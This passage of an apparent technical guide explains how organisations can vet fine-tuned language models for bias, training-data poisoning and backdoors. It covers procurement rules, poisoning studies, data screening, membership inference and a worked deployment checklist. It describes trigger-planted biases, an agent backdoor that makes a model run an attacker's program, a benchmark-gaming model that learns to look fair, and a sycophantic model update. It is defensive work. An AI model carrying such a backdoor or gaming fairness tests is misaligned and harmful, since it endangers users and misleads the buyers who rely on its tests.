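US federal agencies must also address political slant when they buy language models. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two "unbiased AI principles" for these models. A model should be truthful, and it should be neutral and nonpartisan. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts. It also allows them to ask a vendor for its bias test results and for details of any fine-tuning by a company other than the developer. Models under a free, open-source licence are exempt, although agencies should still check them before use. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

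The guidance doesn't set a test or a passing score, and the two principles can conflict. Suppose a tester collects 100 claims from each of two political parties, and 30 of one party's claims are false, compared with 20 of the other's. A model that disputes only the false claims, and all of them, is accurate, but it disputes one party 50% more often. That is slanted if neutrality means disputing both parties equally often, but not if it means applying the same standard of evidence to both. The order also forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A test can measure a slant in the outputs but can't establish whether anyone intended it.

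The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many federal contracts, has since dropped most references to the principles from its clause for AI purchases, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause, effective from 19 October 2026, requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. The government can test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and a contractor has seven days to report any change that materially increases bias. A contractor will therefore need to repeat the bias tests each time it replaces one fine-tune with another.

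The new wording is still disputed. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the original requirement unworkable and welcomes the change. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological" means different things to different people. The GSA says the revision clarifies what contractors have to do. A buyer outside government also has to define bias. Before seeing any results, the buyer should write down which questions count and what an acceptable answer looks like.

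### Bias planted behind a trigger

An attacker could plant a bias that appears only under a certain condition, such as one employer's name. Averaging over all inputs would hide it. If the model has a 30-point gap in 1% of cases and no gap elsewhere, the average gap is 0.3 points. Detecting that would take more than 40,000 pairs if the two inputs got different decisions in 5% of pairs. A few dozen pairs would probably be enough if the tester used only inputs that met the condition.

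The tester should therefore repeat a small paired test under many conditions, varying the employer, job, location, language and format, and calculate the gap for each. With so many tests, some gaps will appear by chance, so the tester should confirm any gap on new pairs. This works only for conditions the tester thinks to include. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, the tester has to use the methods for trigger search instead.

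Planting a bias may require adjusting very few parameters. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested whether a tiny adapter could bring out a racial bias in a model that judged mortgage applications. The training lowered approvals for applicants with Black names and held them steady for those with White names. It adjusted 5,888 numbers in a model with 12 billion parameters, about one for every two million. An ordinary paired test should reveal a strong bias of this kind, because the names alone trigger it. The bias would be much harder to find if it also depended on a rare second condition.

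A gap that appears under only one condition doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Karvonen and Marks found that details about Meta had a similar effect on models that nobody is known to have tampered with. Even if the base model has no such gap, the cause could be an attacker or a side effect of the training data, as with DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

### How a biased model can get a good score

BBQ has been public since 2022, so its questions may be in the training data of any recent model, and a publisher can also fine-tune on them deliberately. A model trained on them may have learned to answer "can't be determined" to questions in that format without treating people more fairly elsewhere. To check for this, the tester can rewrite some of the questions with new names, settings and wording. If the model scores much worse on the new versions, the original score probably overstated its fairness.

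A model that refuses to decide can also look fair. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly every applicant, which left little room for a gap between groups, so they used an older version. Dropping unreadable answers can also make a model look fair if it refuses more often for one group. The tester should report refusals separately for each group, along with the overall selection rate. A refusal to answer a question about history may be censorship, although declining to guess is correct on an ambiguous BBQ question.

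Definitions of fairness can conflict too. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 60 qualified in the first and 40 in the second. A model that selects exactly the qualified people makes no mistakes, but the ratio of its selection rates is 0.67, well below 0.8. Selecting 50 people from each group would equalise the rates, but would mean rejecting 10 qualified people from the first group and accepting 10 unqualified people from the second. No model can satisfy both definitions here, so the buyer has to choose one, and the law may limit the choice.

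Paired tests avoid this conflict because both versions of an application have the same qualifications, but they measure only whether the model reacts to the name or other detail that changed. A model that marks down every applicant with a career break could pass a test that swaps male and female names and still select fewer women. To catch this, the tester also needs selection rates for applicants whose careers vary as real careers do.

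## Tracing and testing a model's training data

Tests of a model's answers can reveal a bias or a weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests, but not where it came from. The training data may explain it, and may also contain poisoned examples whose effects no test prompt has triggered. How much a buyer can check depends on whether the publisher has documented the data, released it or kept it secret.

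### What a useful record contains

The table shows what a record might contain for a model fine-tuned on hospital discharge letters.

| Entry | Example | What it helps a buyer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Three named hospitals | Who could have added or altered text |
| Date | Written 2019–2023, collected in 2024 | Whether the data could include questions from a later test |
| Licence | Research use only | Whether the buyer may use the model commercially |
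| Collection method | Hospital staff exported the letters | Whether outsiders had a chance to tamper with them |
| Filtering | Removed letters under 50 words | Which patients the data may leave out |
| Transformations | A named AI model replaced patients' names | What another model may have introduced |
| File hashes | One for each data file | Whether a copy is the one the record describes |

Only the hashes can be checked by calculation, and only by someone who has the files. A matching hash doesn't prove that the publisher trained the model on those files.

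Many publishers record far less than this. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study that found model cards for only 44.2% of the models it examined on Hugging Face.

### Dataset audits and bills of materials

If the publisher names public datasets, somebody may already have investigated them. Legal and AI experts traced the sources and licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 popular collections for *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023). Their online tool lets users filter datasets by these details and produces a summary card for each. A buyer can compare the licence on the card with the one on the hosting site, but the card can't show that a particular model was trained on that dataset. It also describes the dataset as the auditors found it, so it can't reveal later changes to a copy.

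A bill of materials is a list of parts, an idea software developers borrowed from manufacturing. An AI bill of materials lists models and datasets as well as software components. The two leading formats for software are SPDX, which dates from 2010, and CycloneDX, which *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) describes as more focused on security. CycloneDX 1.6 became an international standard, ECMA-424, in June 2024, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026).

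SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that the dataset profile covers origins, suppliers, collection, preprocessing, intended uses, known biases and sensitive data. CycloneDX can also describe models and datasets.

The main benefit is that software can search these files. If researchers discover that a dataset is poisoned, an organisation with 200 models can quickly find the ones that list it. The search will miss any model whose publisher left the dataset out. Tools that validate the files check only their format, so they won't detect missing or false entries.

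### The EU's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, companies that release general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the training data, even for free, open-source models. Models released before that date have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Among other things, the company has to:

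- name each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data for its type of content
- list the top 10% of the websites it scraped, ranked by amount of content (for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is lower)
- state whether it trained on users' data or on text written by AI models, and name any model on the market that wrote such text
- describe how it removed illegal content

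The entry on AI-written text can help a buyer worried about subliminal learning identify the teacher model. The form requires much less detail about private data. A company has to name a private dataset only if the dataset's use is already public knowledge, and it doesn't have to give the proportions of its sources. It reports the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

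Someone who modifies another company's model needs a summary only if the change is large enough to legally make them the provider of a new model. Many small fine-tunes probably don't meet that threshold. The summary covers only the added data and names the base model, so the buyer also needs the base model's summary.

Compliance started slowly. By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on up to 242 points each. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, did best, with 93% for transparency, while Phi-4's document got 33%. Microsoft answered a question about Phi-4's data sources by stating that it follows the laws on personal information. The researchers didn't compare the documents with the training data, so a complete but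 false summary could have scored well.

In March 2026, an official from the Commission's AI Office said that larger companies were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The office gained enforcement powers that August. Within weeks it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

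However, the European Commission says the office won't check whether a company trained on specific works. A consultation that closed on 3 November 2026 raised the possibility of independent audits and record-keeping duties. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the Commission hasn't said which options it prefers.

| Record | What a buyer can check | What the buyer has to take on trust |
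|---|---|---|
| Data Provenance Initiative card | A public dataset's sources and licence | That the model was trained on that dataset |
| AI bill of materials | Which models list the same dataset, and file hashes if the publisher includes them | That the list is complete and accurate |
| EU summary | Whether a named public dataset or website has known problems | Most details of private data, and the truth of the summary |

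### How few poisoned documents are enough

A source too small to appear in even an honest summary of the training data can still poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

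The researchers trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and trained each combination three times.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random tokens:

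perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability of each token. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for models of every size. With 100, the attack didn't work.

The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. A public dataset making up 3% of that training data would have 7.8 billion tokens, more than 18,000 times as many as the 250 documents.

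Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the attack worked. A supplier therefore can't offset poisoned examples by adding clean data.

The study has limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters, is small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. The researchers also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor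 that made a model switch from English to German.

### An agent backdoor that survived later training

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. They trained models of three sizes from scratch, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and none of the later data. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would run an attacker's program.

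| Parameters | Success with a trigger that occurs naturally on the target's computer | Success with a rare string the attacker has to insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a figure of 92.7% would correspond to a success rate of about 8% per attempt. That is still serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

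Ordinary testing did not reveal the backdoor. Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and after pretraining, the poisoned models' average scores on general benchmarks were within one point of the clean models'.

The main experiment used about 100 million tokens of poison, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier study. However, the largest model still sometimes issued the command when the researchers poisoned only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier amount. The researchers trained all three model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so the study can't show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data, but it suggests that larger models are more vulnerable to the same poison.

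### Screening the examples before training

An organisation that commissions a fine-tune can ask for the training examples and screen them before training. Removing exact duplicates catches only careless attackers, but comparing the short word sequences that two texts share can also find near-duplicates.

It is often more useful to look for a phrase that goes with an unusual kind of answer, since a backdoored model has to learn such a link. One measure is:

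lift = share of examples with the phrase that have the answer type / share of all examples that have it

Suppose 3% of the answers in a dataset contain a web link, but the share is 98% among examples with a particular phrase. The lift, which is the ratio of the two rates, is about 33, so someone should read those examples. Harmless instructions such as "Translate into French" can also have a high lift. If the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase, it may not show up, because its wording varies.

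Outlier detection converts each example into an embedding and flags those far from the rest, or small groups that are unusually alike. It tends to flag legitimate examples in rare languages or specialist subjects, and to miss poisoned examples that resemble ordinary text.

If a test has already revealed a bad answer, influence estimates can help find the examples that caused it. The gradient g(x) is a list of numbers showing how the loss, or prediction error, on a text x would change if each weight increased slightly. One step of training on an example z, with step size η, changes the loss on a bad answer x by approximately:

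change in loss = −η g(z) · g(x)

For a model with two weights, let g(z) be (2, −1) and g(x) be (1.5, −0.5). Their dot product is 3.5, so with a step size of 0.01, training on z lowers the loss on the bad answer by about 0.035, making that answer more likely. The tester scores each training example by adding up these estimates over copies of the model saved during training, then reads the highest-scoring examples. To trace a backdoor this way, the tester must already have an input that triggers it.

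Scoring examples by trait doesn't require a bad answer. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, first found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. For each training example, the tester compares the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would have given itself:

score = (activity for the dataset's answer − activity for the model's own answer) · v

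Here v is the direction for the trait. A high average score predicts that fine-tuning will strengthen the trait, so the supplier can remove the examples responsible before training. The tester has to choose the traits in advance.

### Measuring how well a screen works

A screen's detection rate on one dataset is a poor guide to its rate on another, because the rate depends heavily on how the attacker wrote the poisoned examples. An organisation can measure the rate on its own data by planting harmless examples before screening. If it plants 50 and the screen finds them all, the true detection rate for that kind of example is probably at least 94%, but it may be much lower for other kinds.

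Suppose a dataset of 100,000 examples contains 250 poisoned ones, and the screen flags 90% of the poisoned examples and 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 225 poisoned examples and about 1,000 clean ones, so about 18% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. A few people could read all the flagged examples in a few days.

The screen also misses 25 poisoned examples, and nobody knows whether 25 is too few to do harm. In the pretraining study, 100 documents weren't enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. But Souly and colleagues cite fine-tuning experiments in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases negatively. An attacker who expects a screen can plant more examples.

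### Testing whether a text was in the training data

When the publisher withholds the data, a tester can still try membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in it. Models usually predict text they have trained on slightly better than similar new text. The simplest test calculates the average loss for a text x of n tokens:

loss(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.77. The tester concludes that the text was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold.

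A famous proverb would have a low loss in almost any model, so the tester should compare the result with that of a reference model:

score(x) = reference model's loss − suspect model's loss

A text's score is its loss in the reference model minus its loss in the suspect model. If both models have a loss of 0.6 on a common proverb, its score is 0. If an obscure memo has a loss of 3.1 in the reference model and 2.4 in the suspect model, its score is 0.7, which is much better evidence that the suspect model trained on it.

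*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) evaluated several methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data. On models whose training data was public, the methods barely beat guessing in most settings. They struggled because a large model is trained on most of its texts only about once, and new texts often overlap with the training texts. Some earlier tests had seemed to work because the unseen texts were newer than the training texts, so a tester could tell the two groups apart by their dates and subjects without using the model.

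Stronger tests followed. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many reference models on different random parts of a dataset. For each text, a tester can then compare models that trained on it with models that didn't:

Λ(x) = log [P(loss | trained on x) / P(loss | not trained on x)]

Suppose the losses average 1.9 for the first group of models and 2.1 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each. If the suspect model's loss is 1.9, Λ is 0.125, so that loss is only 1.13 times as likely if the model trained on the text as if it didn't. This kind of test beat guessing on models with up to 1 billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. It also requires training many models, which few buyers could afford.

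Fine-tuning data should be easier to test because the tester can compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. If the fine-tuned model has a much lower loss on a text, this suggests that the fine-tuning data included that text or something like it. But a model fine-tuned on discharge letters will predict all discharge letters better, so the tester also needs to compare the result with those for similar letters that the supplier never had.

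### Combining evidence from many texts

Dataset inference tests whether a model trained on a whole collection. It compares the average score of n texts from the collection with that of n similar texts that the model can't have seen. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ in both groups, the test statistic is:

z = difference in average score / (σ √(2/n))

Suppose the difference is 0.05 and σ is 0.5. For individual texts, that gives an AUC of only about 0.53, but the evidence accumulates:

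| Texts in each group | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 7.07 | below 0.000001 |

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2024) combined several membership scores in this way. It distinguished training texts from held-out texts in parts of the Pile, a public training dataset, with no false positives.

The result is reliable only if the unseen texts closely resemble the texts being tested. If a newspaper compared its 2022 articles with its 2026 articles, a model might predict the older ones better only because the newer ones mention people and events it has never encountered. Unpublished articles from 2022 would be a better comparison if they resembled the published ones in subject, length and editing. Without such texts, a small p-value may reflect a difference between the groups other than whether the model was trained on them.

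Data owners can avoid this problem by planning ahead. A hospital could write 1,000 versions of an invented sentence, choose one at random and include it in the letters it gives a supplier. Later, it could calculate the loss of another of the supplier's models on each version. If that model was not trained on the letters, the chosen version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. A model may not memorise a sentence that appears only once in its training data, so the hospital should plant several sentences or repeat one.

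A positive result from any of these tests is evidence that the publisher used certain data, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the publisher didn't. A buyer therefore can't use these tests to confirm a claim such as "trained only on licensed text". The tests also require a copy of the text being checked, so they can't discover poisoned documents that the buyer doesn't know about.

### Proving which data produced a model

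A developer who is willing to cooperate can offer better evidence. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose checking a model against its training records. A check along these lines has four steps:

1. The developer records hashes of the data in training order, the code and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices).
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at regular intervals.
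3. A verifier chooses some intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and checks that the weights come out close to the developer's.
4. The verifier also checks that each checkpoint predicts the data it has just trained on slightly better than data scheduled for later.

The weights won't match exactly, so the verifier has to allow some difference, and an attacker might be able to hide a small change within that margin. If the seed comes from a public source of random numbers, the developer can't choose starting weights that contain a hidden pattern like the ones used in the cryptographic backdoors.

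Repeating only part of the training saves money but may miss tampering. Suppose the record has 100 intervals and the verifier repeats five. This costs about 5% of the original training, or about $500,000 in computing for a $10 million run. If the developer tampered with one interval, the verifier has a 5% chance of choosing it. If the developer tampered with ten, the chance of choosing at least one is about 42%.

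Storing checkpoints adds to the cost. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 GB at 16 bits each, but restarting training also requires other saved values, which can bring each checkpoint to about 84 GB. A hundred checkpoints would need 8.4 TB. The developer would also have to show the verifier the training data, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

Even a perfect match shows only that the developer used the recorded data. If the data contained 250 poisoned documents when the developer recorded it, the model would pass, so the verifier still needs to screen the data.

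A buyer who commissions a fine-tune can often afford to repeat the training run. The contract should require the supplier to hand over the training examples in the order they were used, the code, the random seed and the exact revision of the base model. The buyer then trains two copies and measures how much their weights differ. If the supplier's model differs from both copies much more than the copies differ from each other, the supplier needs to explain why.

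## Combining the checks into a decision to deploy

A company that downloads a fine-tuned model usually can't demand the training data and repeat the training run, as it could if it had commissioned the model. Suppose a firm with 40 programmers wants a coding assistant that will read its code, suggest changes and run tests. The firm finds a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, which a small publisher has released only as a 4-bit GGUF file.

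### The checks in order of cost

The firm should start with the cheapest checks, because any of them can rule the model out before anyone spends days on testing.

| Check | What the firm needs | Possible bad result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher and hashes | The repository page and the downloaded files | The account imitates another publisher, or a hash doesn't match | Reject |
| File contents | A malware scanner and a script that calculates where the GGUF file should end | Malware, unexplained bytes or a failed scan | Reject |
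| Chat template | The original developer's template | Added instructions, web addresses or commands | Reject if they look hostile, otherwise use the developer's template |
| Lineage | The claimed base model, several unrelated coding models and about 3,000 short prompts | The claimed base model doesn't stand out | Ask the publisher, and don't rely on comparisons with that base model |
| Behaviour and bias | The base model, coding tasks, dangerous requests and paired prompts | More insecure code, fewer refusals or a new bias | Reject, or limit what the model does |
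| Trigger search | A graphics processor for hours or days | A phrase that changes the model's behaviour | Reject if the phrase works when a tester types it in |
| Training data | The publisher's cooperation | A phrase that goes with an unusual kind of answer | Reject, or retrain without those examples |

If a model passes a check, the firm moves on to the next one. The first three checks might take an hour or two. From the lineage test onwards, someone has to run the model, and they should do so on an isolated machine.

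Suppose the hashes match and the file ends where it should, but the template differs from the original developer's in eleven lines. Ten deal with tools, and the other instructs the model to prefer a particular software library. The publisher may just like that library, but whoever controls it could later add malicious code. The firm switches to the developer's template and uses it for all later tests.

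The lineage test supports the claimed base model, but rounding in the 4-bit weights would hide the changes the firm wants to examine by comparing weights. A 4-bit format gives each weight in a group one of about 16 values. If the group spans four standard deviations, those values are about 0.27 standard deviations apart, and the typical rounding error is 0.27/√12, or about 8% of the typical size of a weight. The ordinary fine-tunes that Khilar measured differed from their base model by only about 0.1%. The firm asks the publisher for the full-precision weights and gets no reply, so it should record the weight comparisons as not done rather than passed.

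For the behaviour tests, the firm quantises the base model in the same way as the fine-tuned one, so that rounding affects both, and gives them the same 400 coding tasks. CodeQL finds security weaknesses in 72 of the base model's answers (18%) and 84 of the fine-tuned model's (21%). If 40 tasks went wrong only for the fine-tuned model and 28 only for the base model, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is −1 to 7 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 1,600 tasks and the same proportions, the interval is 1 to 5 points, so the fine-tuned model almost certainly writes more insecure code. That is a good reason to use the base model instead, unless the firm needs something that only the fine-tuned model can do.

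### Why most alarms are false

Düzgün found five malicious models in the Malspark scan, which covered 226,310 GGUF repositories. That is 0.0022%. Suppose someone ran a scanner on all of these repositories, and it caught 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones:

true alarms = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

false alarms = 0.01 × 226,305 ≈ 2,260

Only about one alarm in 500 would be real. At an hour per alarm, one person would need more than a year to find the four or five malicious models. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

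The five are known cases, and the true number may be much higher. Düzgün looked for hostile templates and hidden bytes, so the count would not include a backdoor trained into the weights. If 500 of the repositories were malicious, the same scanner would raise 450 true alarms and about 2,260 false ones, so about one in six alarms would be real.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a site like Hugging Face than for the firm. If the firm checks ten models a year with this scanner, it can expect about one false alarm per decade, and if it can't explain an alarm, it can choose another model. Running more scanners makes false alarms more common, though. Five independent scanners that each wrongly flag 5% of clean models would together flag about 23% of them.

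The firm also didn't pick its model at random from the site, so the model's source affects how likely an alarm is to be right. An alarm about a model from a new account with a copied model card deserves more weight than the same alarm about a developer's well-known release.

### What zero false positives proves

Scanner developers often report that their tool flagged none of the clean models they tried. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of that happening with n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is:

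f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This f is the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's scanner on 13 clean models and flagged none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/13, or 23%, for the false positive rate, and the exact formula gives 21%. A rate of one in five is therefore unlikely, but the test doesn't quite rule it out. They argue that false positives are unlikely because a candidate trigger has to change the model's behaviour a great deal before the scanner flags it. The argument is sensible, but 13 models are too few to confirm it.

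A scanner's developers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that its false positive rate is below 1%, and about 150,000 to show that it is below 1 in 50,000. These limits hold only for models like the ones tested, so a scanner tested only on general chatbots may have a different false positive rate on coding models.

### When several clean results share a blind spot

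Suppose three scanners each miss 20% of backdoored models. If their misses were independent, only 0.8% of backdoored models (0.2³) would get past all three. But if 15% of backdoored models have a backdoor triggered by a topic, and none of the scanners can detect that kind, at least 15% will get past all three, and adding a fourth scanner of the same type would hardly help.

The scanners that Bullwinkel and colleagues compared have this problem. BAIT assumes that the backdoor always produces the same text. ICLScan requires the tester to know the target behaviour, and its original version couldn't evaluate generated code. Microsoft's scanner mainly looks for fixed trigger phrases. If the firm's model wrote weak encryption whenever a request concerned payments, the code would differ each time and no single phrase would recur in the poisoned examples, so all three scanners would probably miss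 the backdoor.

Comparisons with the base model can also all miss the same problem. In guidance written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from six other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is compromised. The same applies to a reference model. If the base model has the payments backdoor, the fine-tuned model can inherit it and still pass the lineage test, the weight comparison and the before-and-after tests.

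It is better to add a check that relies on different evidence. The firm might ask the model for payment, login and encryption code and run CodeQL on the answers, regardless of what the base model produces. It could also have another developer's model review the code, since two unrelated models are less likely to share a backdoor.

### Changes that require a new scan

An approval applies to one exact combination of weights, template, adapter and settings.

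| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New revision | Compare the hash of every file with the approved version, then repeat the checks that depend on the changed files |
| New chat template | Read the differences, then repeat the behaviour tests, including any that use tools |
| New adapter | Check the adapter's files and base model, then repeat the behaviour tests and trigger search with the adapter loaded |
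| Merge | Repeat every check on the merged model |
| New quantisation | Repeat the file checks, behaviour and bias tests, and trigger search |

Giving a model a new permission calls for new tests, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A model that behaved well when it could only suggest code may behave differently once it can run commands.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. The registry works best if the organisation's software loads only the versions in it. An insider could still replace an approved file and update its registry entry. The Centre's earlier deployment guidance (2024) recommends letting only a few privileged users access model weights and requiring two people for each action, so that one stolen password isn't enough.

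A firm needs to rescan approved models occasionally, even if they haven't changed. When researchers publish the hashes of a malicious model, the firm can search its registry for those hashes in minutes.

### What official guidance recommends

Most official documents on this subject are advice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a guide to open-source software in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), the guide recommends that organisations check whether they can see enough of an open model's training data and training process. If they can't, it recommends that they treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and manage its risks more strictly. Few developers publish their training data, so this applies to most open models, including those from large companies. CyberScoop's *CISA issues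 recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* quotes an official who "encourages" federal civilian agencies to follow the guide, so it seems to be optional even for them.

The Australian guidance, which the NSA co-signed, recommends the registry as well as file formats that can't run code, a bill of materials for each model, and monitoring of inputs and outputs. The agencies suggest using model scanners but warn that their effectiveness can be hard to verify.

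They also recommend pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, which can disrupt malware hidden in the weights and reduce some poisoning. But some backdoors survive further training, and others activate only after fine-tuning or quantisation, so a firm that follows this advice should test the model again afterwards.

NIST has finished little for buyers of language models. It is writing sets of security controls for AI, and *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one for organisations that adapt and use language models. The project got its current name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". So far NIST has released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which doesn't cover a coding assistant. NIST has finished its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, but describes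 it as voluntary guidance.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. The 2025 edition includes supply chain weaknesses and the poisoning of data and models. The list is a useful checklist but has no legal force.

### What the law requires

The main binding rules are in the EU's AI Act, and they depend on a company's role and what it does with the model. For example, a company that releases a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training data, but a company that only uses the model doesn't.

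The Act's stricter duties apply to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Article 15 requires companies that build high-risk systems to protect them, where appropriate, against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components. Article 26 requires companies that use such systems to assign people to oversee them and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

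An assistant for the firm's own programmers probably isn't high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require the firm to scan it. If the personnel department later used the same model to rank applicants in the EU, the high-risk duties would apply from December 2027. The registry should therefore record what each model is approved to do as well as which files it contains.

Contracts can also create duties. Under the General Services Administration's clause, a supplier to the US government may have to report within seven days a change that increases bias. Neither that clause nor the AI Act specifies which backdoor scanner a buyer should use or what score counts as a pass.

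### Limiting the damage from a missed problem

The firm should plan for the possibility that every check has missed something. It can run the assistant on a server that can't open connections to the internet, and let it work on a temporary copy of the code with no passwords or access keys. If a hidden instruction made the model try to download and run a script, as in timdedid's templates, the download would fail. A programmer could still copy a command like Mir2k's from the chat window and run it on a laptop, so laptops need their own protection.

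Network limits also don't help against insecure code, because the programmers themselves add it to the product. All code from the assistant should go through a security scanner and human review, with closer review for code that handles payments, logins or encryption.

Logs are useful even if nobody notices anything wrong at the time. The firm should record the full text the model receives after the template has run, along with its answers and any commands it issues, and store the records where the assistant can't change them. If researchers discover a trigger a year later, the firm can search the logs for it and review only the code from the affected sessions, instead of everything the assistant ever wrote.

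The firm must also be able to withdraw the model itself. Casper and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o update from April 2025, which OpenAI reversed after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Nobody can recall an open model this way, because every downloaded copy keeps working. The firm needs a list of the machines that run each model and a second approved model to switch to.

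Choosing a better-documented model reduces the need for these checks. Casper and colleagues note that models with complex supply chains are more vulnerable to a single person adding a backdoor. In the example, the firm can't examine the fine-tuned model's full-precision weights, knows nothing about its training data and has measured a rise in insecure code. If the original developer provides signed files and a fuller record of the training data, the firm should use the base model, quantise it itself and run the behaviour tests on that copy.
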